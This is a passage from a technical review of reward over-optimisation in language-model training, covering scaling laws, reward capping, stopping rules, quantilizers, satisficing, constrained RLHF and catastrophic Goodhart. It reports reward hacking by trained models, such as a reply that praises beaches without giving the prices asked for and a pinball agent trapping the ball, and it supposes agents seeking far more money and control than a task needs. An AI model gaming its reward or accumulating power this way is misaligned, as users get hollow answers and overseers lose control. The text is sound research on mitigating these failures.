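Gao and colleagues left open how far a model can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an answer from a simple model of selection. They treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A KL budget of K allows roughly as much selection as taking the best of e^K answers, while M comparisons carry information about at most 2M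 answers. They prove that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Raising the budget K above roughly log(pM) brings no further benefit, because the data can't be used to tell which of the extra candidates are good. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons therefore raises the useful budget by only about 4.6 units of KL divergence. The result is an upper limit on the gain, so it indicates where more optimisation stops helping but doesn't predict how much harm it does.

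Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score under best-of-n grew in line with √(log M), which accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well. They used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates KL-penalised training. It is still unknown whether an actual reinforcement learning run, or a dataset of human judgements, follows the same law.

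### More accurate judges can train worse models

The proxies so far scored each answer with a single number. Developers now also use language models as judges, which compare two answers in words. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of judge for short stories, one that reasons before giving its verdict and one that gives only the verdict. They then used each judge to train story-writing models with DPO on freshly sampled pairs of stories. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

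The reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of stories, but the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. The reasoning judges' writers also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points on a chess-style rating scale, compared with 60 for the verdict-only judges' writers. In another test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a judge will withstand optimisation.

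This ranking depends on the gold evaluator, which was also a verdict-only model from the same family. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the verdict-only story in 42, which is inconclusive. Runs could also get a high gold score despite a severe loss of variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only run began with the same line.

The weakest KL setting worked best, with the peak gold rating rising from 357 to 1,122 as the coefficient fell from 0.1 to 0.002. Even at that setting, the recorded KL divergence was below 1, whereas OpenAI has reported that on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of around 10 before the true objective began to fall. The story-writing runs in this test were therefore probably well short of their peak, and before that point a tighter constraint only holds back improvement.

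### Capping the reward

A run that has passed its peak should respond in the opposite way. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in Gemma2-2B trained with PPO. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but raised the win rate, as judged by another language model. Capping the reward, so that every answer above a certain score earned the same amount, had a similar effect, and a lower cap helped more.

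Without such limits, the model learned to write text that scored well without answering the user's question. When a user asked how the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas compared, one trained model praised the beaches, spas and golf at length but gave no prices.

Fu and colleagues recommend a smooth limit in place of a hard ceiling. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference model's answer to the same prompt and applies the logistic function:

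reward = σ( s(y) − s(y_ref) ).

The result, between 0 and 1, is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. Training starts near a difference of 0, where the curve is steepest, so early progress is fast. The reward then flattens as the answers improve. The researchers found that this probability matched actual win rates fairly well up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that.

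The flattening also hides real differences between good answers. Two answers that score 4 and 6 points above the reference get shaped rewards of 0.982 and 0.998. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the optimal model would raise the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by only 17%. For two answers that score 0 and 2 points above the reference, the same raw difference would multiply the odds by about 45. Flattening is sensible if high scores are mostly error, but it discards useful information if the scores still distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

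The comparison with other methods shows that a bounded reward isn't enough. The table gives win rates after one pass through the data, measured against the model before reinforcement learning and adjusted for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0 |
| Logarithm of a centred sigmoid | 47.6 |
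| Average of several reward models' weights, no cap | 60.7 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 |

The clipped reward has a ceiling at every moment, yet it failed as badly as the raw score, probably because the ceiling depends on the running mean and rises as the model's scores rise. Similarly, a KL penalty constrains a model less when developers keep replacing the reference model. PAR instead measures from a fixed reference. When training continued for a second pass, the win rates of the averaged and rescaled rewards declined, but PAR's did not.

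PAR's benefit may come more from steadier training than from a better endpoint. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of only 0.005 in these comparisons. Even with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal model could then multiply the odds of one answer over another by up to e^200, a limit too loose to offer useful protection. The bounded reward did steady the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward and that large scores destabilise.

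The effect was accordingly smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which would restore much of the difference that the sigmoid had flattened. In one GRPO run on Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score. It still fell to about 0.62 with PAR, while DPO reached about 0.74. On Qwen3-4B-Base, where the raw score caused no collapse, PAR brought no clear benefit. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is a longer period of good performance, which gives developers more room for error in choosing when to stop. The reward curve tends to level off during that period, so it can help them choose.

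### What the fitted curves can forecast

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6) before running the experiment up to n = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10). The formula predicted the new results well. Its constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could also predict the peak gold score for different sizes.

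The general shape has carried over to other settings better than the specific numbers. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted their win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The reinforcement learning and best-of-n curves look alike near the peak and diverge beyond it, so data from around the peak is not enough to determine how bad a much longer run would be.

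A developer with a new model and a new reward has to refit the constants, which requires measurements of true quality. These must be precise, because the location of the peak under reinforcement learning depends exponentially on α/δ. In the earlier example, an error of 0.1 in δ moved the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20. The proxy score can't replace these measurements. Gao and colleagues found it harder to model than the gold score and never obtained a satisfactory fit.

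They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends may not hold for models that can. Their gold model leaves out any difference between what human raters choose and what people want.

### Stopping rules with a guarantee

Another approach is to assume a limit on how wrong the proxy can be, and stop optimising before any true reward within that limit could start to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) works out such a rule for small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. It describes an agent's behaviour as a list of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in the space of such lists, and the error in the proxy is the angle between its direction and that of the true reward.

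If the angle is below 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction also increases the true reward. But frequencies can't fall below zero, so the agent eventually reaches an edge of the space and has to follow it. Following the edge still increases the proxy, though more slowly, but may decrease the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of a large set of randomly generated cases.

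Suppose the developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the agent's current direction is less than 90° − θ from the proxy, it is less than 90° from the true reward, so the true reward is still rising. The direction meets this condition as long as the proxy increases, per unit of distance moved, at more than sin θ times its maximum rate. If θ is 30°, training should stop when the proxy's rate of improvement has fallen to half its maximum.

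The rule prevented a decline in every experiment. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward on average, depending on the environment, because it protects against the worst reward consistent with θ. If the true angle exceeds θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Developers could estimate θ from expert judgements of the true reward. For a language model, though, the list of frequencies would need an entry for every token after every possible text, so developers would have to approximate it from samples, which Karwowski and colleagues expect to require a lot of computation and give noisy results.

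### Finding the turning point without retraining

With best-of-n, developers can adjust the strength of optimisation after training, and the mathematics is simpler. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that as n increases, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, so if it rises and then falls, it has a single peak.

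Their algorithm, HedgeTune, ranks a sample of answers by proxy score and records the true value at each rank. Under best-of-n, the chosen answer's rank u, on a scale from 0 to 1, has probability density n·u^(n−1). Developers can therefore use one set of scored answers to calculate the expected true value for any n, and find the n at which it stops rising. For the refusal example at the start of this section, the method gives n = 19.

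Khalaf and colleagues also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is the score. At λ = 0 all n answers are equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In a test with artificial errors in the top 5% of proxy scores, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring answer, once n reached about 50. They also tested trained proxies with 44 million parameters, using a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and an established reward model to supply the true reward. Tuning found the λ that gave the most true reward when over-optimisation occurred, and correctly set λ to zero when the proxy was wrong throughout.

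A third variant draws the number of answers to sample from a Poisson distribution. When the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, it closely matches the optimum of KL-penalised training, so developers could try many penalty strengths without training a model for each. But actual training may not reach that optimum, so a peak found this way might not transfer to a training run.

The calibration needs true scores, from people or from a judge too expensive for everyday use, and enough of them to include the rare failures. In the refusal example, a sample of 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing no harmful one. If it contained none, HedgeTune would find no turning point, and the developers would conclude that a larger n is always better.

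## Quantilizers, thresholds and satisficing

A sample of 500 replies with no harmful ones puts a likely ceiling on the rate of harmful replies. If more than 0.6% of the model's replies were harmful, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding none in a sample that size. Given such a ceiling, developers can limit the damage from selection by capping how much more likely selection can make any given reply. They don't need to know which replies are harmful or how the scorer rates them.

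### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a decision rule called the quantilizer around this idea and presented it at a workshop in 2016. The rule needs a score and a base distribution, a source of options that the developers trust, such as the actions a person might take or the replies of the reference model. It ranks the options by score and keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the base distribution's total probability. It then picks one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the base distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser.

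If r(y) is the base probability of option y, the quantilizer's probability Q(y) is r(y)/q for the options it keeps and zero for the rest. (An option that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability remains.) The guarantee takes two lines. For every option y, and for any harm c(y) that is never negative,

Q(y) ≤ r(y)/q, and therefore

Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ r(y) c(y).

Suppose an action drawn from the base distribution causes a disaster one time in 100,000. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the rate is at most one in 10,000. Over 1,000 independent actions, the chance of at least one disaster could then be about 10%, compared with 1% for the base distribution. The rate rises by the full factor of ten only if the scorer puts every disaster in the top tenth. If disasters are equally common at every score, quantilizing doesn't make them more frequent.

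According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that no rule with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score. The limit has to hold for every possible harm, including one caused by a single option, so no option may have a probability above r(y)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under this cap by giving the best options the maximum probability allowed until the probabilities add up to one.

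A related post, *Another view of quantilizers*, assumes that the score doesn't overestimate the true value by much on average over the base distribution, and that the scorer's errors fall wherever they would do the most damage. The best choice is again a quantilizer, or no action if even the quantilizer can't guarantee a positive result. All of these results assume that the base distribution is trustworthy, and the next section examines that assumption.

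### Two familiar methods under the same limit

Best-of-n sampling obeys a similar bound. It can return a reply only if that reply is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the reply's base probability, whichever scorer is used. The refusal example in the previous section comes close to this limit. Best-of-100 returned a harmful reply 9.5% of the time, and the bound allows at most 10%.

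If the reward lies between 0 and 1, KL-penalised training also has a bound: at its optimum, no reply is more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference model r, where β is the strength of the penalty. For a reward s(y), the optimum is r(y)e^(s(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of e^(s(y)/β) over the reference model. The exponential is at most e^(1/β) because no reward exceeds 1, and Z is at least 1 because no reward is below 0. The bound is 7.4 when β = 0.5, but about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

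Each method's limit in the table is ten. The last column gives the average score each method would get if the base distribution's scores were evenly spread between 0 and 1.

| Method | Limit on the increase | Setting for a limit of ten | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 1/q | q = 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Best-of-n | n | n = 10 | 0.91 |
| KL-penalised optimum, reward from 0 to 1 | e^(1/β) | β = 0.43 | 0.68 |

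The KL-penalised model does worst because its bound is loose in this case. No reply actually becomes more than 2.6 times as likely. A developer who knew how the scores were distributed could lower β to 0.1, which would raise that maximum to ten times and the average score to 0.90.

Without a ceiling on the reward, the last row has no limit. Suppose a scorer gives ordinary replies 0 but mistakenly gives 10 to a disastrous reply that the reference model produces once in 100,000 times. With β = 0.5, the optimal model produces that reply 99.98% of the time. If the developers cap the reward at 1, the rate falls to about one in 13,500. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the rate at one in 10,000 no matter how large the scoring error is, because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

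Limiting the KL divergence itself does not have the same effect, because the divergence is an average over replies. Raising one reply's probability from one in 100,000 to one in ten, a ten-thousandfold increase, takes a divergence of only 0.83. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a larger divergence, 2.3, yet no reply becomes more than ten times as likely.

### Long sequences of decisions

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. The limits on each decision multiply, so if a language model quantilized each token with q = 0.5, a particular 100-token answer could become 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely. The limit on each token would then offer almost no protection against a harmful answer made of individually ordinary words.

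Quantilizing the whole sequence keeps the limit at 1/q but gives up most of the benefit. Suppose a plan consists of 1,000 actions with independent, normally distributed scores. Choosing each action from the top tenth of its options raises the total by about 1,755 standard deviations of a single action's score, while choosing the whole plan from the top tenth of plans raises it by about 55.

The right approach depends on how harm arises. If each disaster results from a single action, choosing actions one at a time is about as safe as choosing whole plans, with a risk of around 10% in the earlier example. If harmless-looking actions can combine to cause harm, only the limit on whole plans is useful. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalises the rule to sequences, assuming independent costs, and shows that computing the result is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

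### Three games with misleading scores

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, split the true reward into a proxy that the agent sees and a remainder that it doesn't. If the remainder is never positive and averages at least −k over human demonstrations, a quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the remainder lowers the expected reward by at most 1.

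The guarantee weakens if the hidden part can be positive as well as negative. Suppose half the demonstrated actions have a hidden value of +100 and half have −100. The average is zero, but the scorer's top tenth could come entirely from the bad half. Carey proves that only pure imitation has any guarantee if the hidden part has no limit in either direction. If the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

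Carey tested the idea by changing the rewards in three standard environments. To build a quantilizer, he ranked human demonstrations by the proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to imitate them. He compared the quantilizers with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and another that maximised the proxy by reinforcement learning.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | Quantilizer compared with imitation |
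|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance moved | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

The maximisers exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the Hopper robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in every task, but they beat plain imitation only in Hopper. This is a modest result, because imitation is simpler and needs no scorer.

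Pinball was the only environment where the theory offered a guarantee, since trapping the ball could only lower the true reward. The quantilizer's disappointing result there doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem applies to an exact quantilizer and Carey's networks only approximated one from samples. A small q leaves few samples; the top 1% contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only four in pinball.

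### Settling for good enough

MIRI describes quantilization as a way to formalise satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Once an option's score reaches a satisficer's threshold, a higher score adds nothing, so the pressure to raise the score ends there.

A satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option it chooses. Suppose developers want an agent to earn at least $1,000 on the stock market. A few sensible trades meet the goal, and so does a scheme that earns a billion dollars by crashing the market. Both are optimal, and nothing in the objective favours the sensible trades. A satisficer might also build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer has some protection against this, because it will almost never build a maximiser if its base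 distribution almost never includes doing so.

The wording of the goal can also bring back the open-ended pressure. If an agent must make its chance of earning $1,000 as high as possible, it prefers a 99.9% chance to a 99% chance, and further precautions always help a little. The agent then has a reason to gather far more money and control than the task needs. A goal that accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of success avoids this, but it doesn't determine which of those plans the agent chooses.

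A reward that runs out can also fail because training doesn't find its optimum. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested rewarding agents for relieving needs that build up over time, like hunger. The agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Relieving needs could earn at most 0.75 in total per episode, and in all 200 layouts checked, at least one way of completing the task earned more.

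Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. With this shortcut, the agents learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, none of 20 runs succeeded with the shortcut and all 20 did without it. The optimal behaviour was to use the reset once or twice and still finish the task, but the trained agents' choices remained nearly random. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run of the first task. The tests used small networks in simple worlds, but they show that a ceiling on the reward, which limits what an agent can gain from a shortcut, doesn't ensure that the agent learns the task when a shortcut is available.

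### Aiming for a range

Aspiration-based designs address the weakness of bare thresholds by setting an upper as well as a lower limit on the result, and by adding safety rules for choosing among acceptable actions. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) replaces the reward with several measurements, such as money spent and fruit bought, and the user specifies a set of acceptable expected totals. For example, a shopper could aim for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than one euro each.

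Before it starts, the agent calculates which expected totals it could still reach after each possible action. It then chooses one action at a time. In the simplest case, there is one measurement and the goal is a single expected total, such as 6. If the agent picks an action after which it could reach any total from 3 to 8, it takes that action and keeps aiming for 6. If the action allows only totals from 0 to 4, the agent pairs it with another that allows totals from 7 to 10 and chooses between them at random. It takes the first with probability 1/3 and then aims for 4, or takes the second with probability 2/3 and then aims for 7, which gives an average of 6. Dima and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure for sets of acceptable totals always meets a feasible goal on average, provided the agent's model of its environment is correct.

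The agent can pick the starting action at each step freely, so developers can use that choice to make it more cautious. Suggested criteria include how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder, and the KL divergence from a default way of acting. Dima and colleagues advise against fully minimising any of these, since that would introduce a new objective to over-optimise. They prefer a random choice that favours safer actions, partly because a random acceptable action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

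An agent that starts as an ordinary satisficer, with a minimum total and no maximum, can later acquire a maximum. The range it aims for tends to shrink from step to step, so it may come to rule out the highest totals it could still reach. It therefore avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

The guarantee covers only averages. An expected total of 100 could come from a coin toss between 0 and 200, so Dima and colleagues also discuss criteria that reduce the variance. The method is hard to apply to language models mainly because it assumes a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state, with known probabilities for the consequences of every action. Preliminary experiments suggest that agents could learn the necessary quantities for a single measurement, but the paper includes no test on a language model.

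### Holding each reward at its useful level

Thresholds have been used in training language models. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small, old model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy reward measured how closely the model's reply matched a human reply in wording, and the other measured how well it matched the human reply's intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other automatic measures of quality and variety as the true score.

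When they maximised either reward alone, the true score rose and then fell. They call the value of each reward at which the true score peaked its proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points. The researchers had to fit a surface to the results of many runs to find that pair.

Their most successful method, ξ-PPO, keeps the model as close as possible to the original, in KL divergence, while holding each reward at its proxy point. It uses Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that change during training. While a reward is below its target, its weight rises and training pushes the reward up. If the reward overshoots, the weight falls and can become negative, so training pushes the reward back down. With a single reward, the exact solution has the same form as the optimum of KL-penalised training, but developers specify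 the target reward and the algorithm finds the penalty strength that achieves it.

The study compared several ways of using the proxy points:

- ξ-PPO had the best true score at the end of training.
- A version that treated the proxy points as minimums came close, but one reward continued to rise past its proxy point.
- A version that maximised the rewards and treated the proxy points as maximums did worse, probably because its training was less stable.
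- Standard training with fixed weights also did worse, even though the researchers chose the weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. When they tripled the length of training, ξ-PPO held up better.

Where the endpoint was set mattered as much as having one. The true score rose quickly but levelled off too early when targets were 10% too low, and targets 10% too high led to over-optimisation. Developers therefore need some access to the true score to choose the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues made this choice easier with a search that adjusts the targets during a single run, but they caution that the range of workable targets was small enough for the search to start near a good one by chance.

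*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model and found that the original smooth bound on the weights made them react too slowly, so they stayed high after the reward had reached its target. The paper replaced that bound with clipping between −1 and 1.

### A limit on average harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a threshold for harm and maximised helpfulness within it. They asked raters to judge the two qualities separately and trained a model of each. The harm model, called a cost model, gives positive scores to harmful replies and negative scores to harmless ones. Training then solves

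maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d is a safety margin. A Lagrange multiplier again sets the balance. It grows while the average cost is too high, which makes training concentrate on reducing harm, and shrinks once the model meets the limit, so that helpfulness takes priority.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a model that follows instructions but has little safety training. On their test prompts, the share of replies that human raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, on a chess-style rating scale.

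These gains don't all come from the threshold, because the researchers also collected new preference data in each round and, from the second round on, added prompts that had provoked harmful replies. A comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the threshold's effect. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the adjustable weight. A finer search between 1 and 5 might have narrowed the difference. But developers would have to repeat that search for each new model, while a threshold can stay the same.

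The limit applies to averages. Dai and colleagues originally wanted it to hold for every reply but relaxed it because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that. If 99 replies have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, and the model passes by almost half a point. The threshold also depends on the cost model, which misclassified about one reply in seven in the final round.

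Several later methods try to strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a method meant to meet it with a high, stated probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs and not just the average, so it could catch the single reply with a cost of 50.

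*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues against using a multiplier at all. The theory behind the multiplier guarantees good results only for an average over the models produced during training, and averaging the weights of large models this way isn't practical. The paper instead uses a penalty equal to a fixed multiple of the amount by which the average cost exceeds the threshold, and zero below it. The pressure to reduce cost doesn't weaken as the model approaches the threshold, but it stops once the average cost is below it.

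### Thresholds at the time of writing

Developers can also apply thresholds while a model writes, without changing its weights. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents one such method, SITAlign, which maximises one reward while requiring others to reach set levels. At each step it samples ten candidate tokens, estimates the final rewards each would lead to, and shifts probability towards the better ones. It estimates the multipliers for the thresholds with a formula, because solving for them exactly at every token would take too long.

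The paper supports its choice of threshold with a small experiment. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 20 replies to each prompt, and a reward model gave them harmlessness scores from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the replies above −12 to be harmless, so the researchers set the threshold there. This shows that higher scores add little beyond some point, but up to a tenth of the replies that pass could be harmful.

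The main test required replies to do at least as well as the baseline on harmlessness half the time. SITAlign met this requirement and had a 22.3% advantage in helpfulness over a leading method that combines rewards with fixed weights. The other method scored higher on harmlessness, so some of that advantage came from accepting a lower safety score. GPT-4 also judged the results, so any blind spots in its judgement affected both the threshold and the evaluation.

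*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation. Its theoretical limit on the KL divergence from the original model assumes bounded rewards. The limit also grows with the number of tokens, which is the problem of repeated decisions again.

### Quantilizing a language model

None of these language-model experiments trains a true quantilizer. Moskovitz et al. and Dai et al. constrain average scores, and SITAlign reweights tokens, but none of the three limits how much more likely a complete answer can become. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

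The closest approach so far is training towards the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to outputs that pass a check. For a pass-or-fail score, this is a quantilizer whose q equals the pass rate. A safety filter that passes 98% of replies makes each passing reply at most 1.02 times as likely as it was under the reference model, but for a mathematics problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts, the limit is a thousand times. Kruszewski and colleagues trained their theorem prover towards this target, but at the setting closest to a true quantilizer, its outputs passed the check only 61.8% of the time. The target's guarantee doesn't apply to a trained network that misses the target in this way.

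An exact quantilizer is easier to build by sampling. Developers can draw 100 answers from the reference model, rank them by score and return one of the top ten at random. Each draw produces a given answer with its base probability and is returned at most one time in ten, so over 100 draws the answer can become at most ten times as likely, as with q = 0.1. Best-of-10 has the same limit, needs only a tenth as many samples and scores only slightly lower. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it averages 0.91, compared with 0.95 for the sampled quantilizer.

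## Why staying close to a reference model can fail

Many of the safeguards described so far limit how far a model moves from a reference model. The most popular is still a penalty on KL divergence, which, according to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback used as of 2026. Such a penalty protects users only if a small divergence keeps errors in the reward from mattering and the reference model itself avoids the harm the developers are worried about, and either condition can fail while the other holds.

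### Rare outputs with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The outcome depends on whether U has a heavy tail under the reference model, meaning that the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The normal distribution has a light tail.

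Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above t is t^(−2), for every t above 1. The average reward is then 2, and one output in a trillion scores above a million. Now suppose training raises the share of those outputs to 0.1%, and leaves the model's behaviour otherwise unchanged. The average reward rises by at least about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The KL divergence from the reference model is only

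0.001 × log( 0.001 / 10^(−12) ) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.02.

With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, the model gains 1,000 in reward for a penalty of 0.002. The penalty is even smaller for rarer outputs with higher scores. If the model produces outputs that score above a billion one time in a million, the average reward still rises by at least about 1,000, but the divergence is about 0.00003.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for any heavy-tailed reward, so there is always a model with an average reward as high as you like and a divergence as small as you like. They extend the proof to language models, whose token probabilities can be adjusted to produce such a distribution of outputs. The model in the example behaves exactly as before 99.9% of the time, so its true value barely changes unless the rare outputs are disastrous. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after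 Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

KL-penalised training also has no endpoint when the reward is heavy-tailed. The formula for the optimal model divides by Z, the average of e^(U/β) over the reference model, and for such a reward Z is infinite at every β. No model is then optimal, so the objective is open-ended despite the penalty.

With light tails, limiting the divergence does limit the reward. For example, if proxy rewards are normally distributed, a divergence of 0.02 can raise the average by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the optimal model grows without limit as β approaches zero.

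Independence is a strong assumption, and the weaker condition that errors average zero at every level of true value is not enough. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, V is normally distributed and the scorer makes large errors on outputs of middling value but none on the rest. Nearly all outputs with very high scores are then middling ones that the scorer overrated. However high the developers set the score threshold, the average true value of the outputs above it stays within one standard deviation of the original average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this general kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

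### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

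Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored only about two points above the average, and the Llama model would almost never write it. Producing it 1% of the time would take a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, whereas in the example a small divergence produced a large gain in reward.

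This is decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart did not affect those two models. It is weaker evidence about current models, which are much larger. The search also covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, though it would be unusual if the errors weren't. Even with a heavy tail, the theorem only establishes that bad models with high rewards exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case the true value could also rise.

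Capping the reward prevents this failure, because a bounded reward has no heavy tail. But the cap can introduce its own error if the true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a capped reward gives a stock-trading agent no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Quantilizers are less vulnerable because they limit how much more likely any output can become. In the example above, a tenfold limit keeps the probability of an output scoring above a million at one in 100 billion. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same work, notes that a cap of this kind still gives positive true value when errors are heavy-tailed. But a quantilizer can lose its benefit if it selects too strictly. Suppose 10% of replies are good, and the scorer gives a huge score to one reply in a thousand, regardless of quality. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns a good reply 99% of the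 time. With q = 0.001, it keeps only the overrated replies and returns a good one 10% of the time, no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing at random among all outputs above a threshold, as some satisficers do. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to where it started.

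### A reference that only imitates

The second failure can occur even if the reward is bounded. Developers might trust a careful person not to do certain things, but the reference model only predicts what people write. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model that stays close to the reference model also stays close to what the careful person would do.

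Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so if A is within a mile of B and B is within a mile of C, then A is within two miles of C. KL divergence doesn't obey this rule. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the trusted person's coin never lands heads. The imitator has learned this almost perfectly, and its coin lands heads 0.5% of the time. The trained model copies the imitator exactly.

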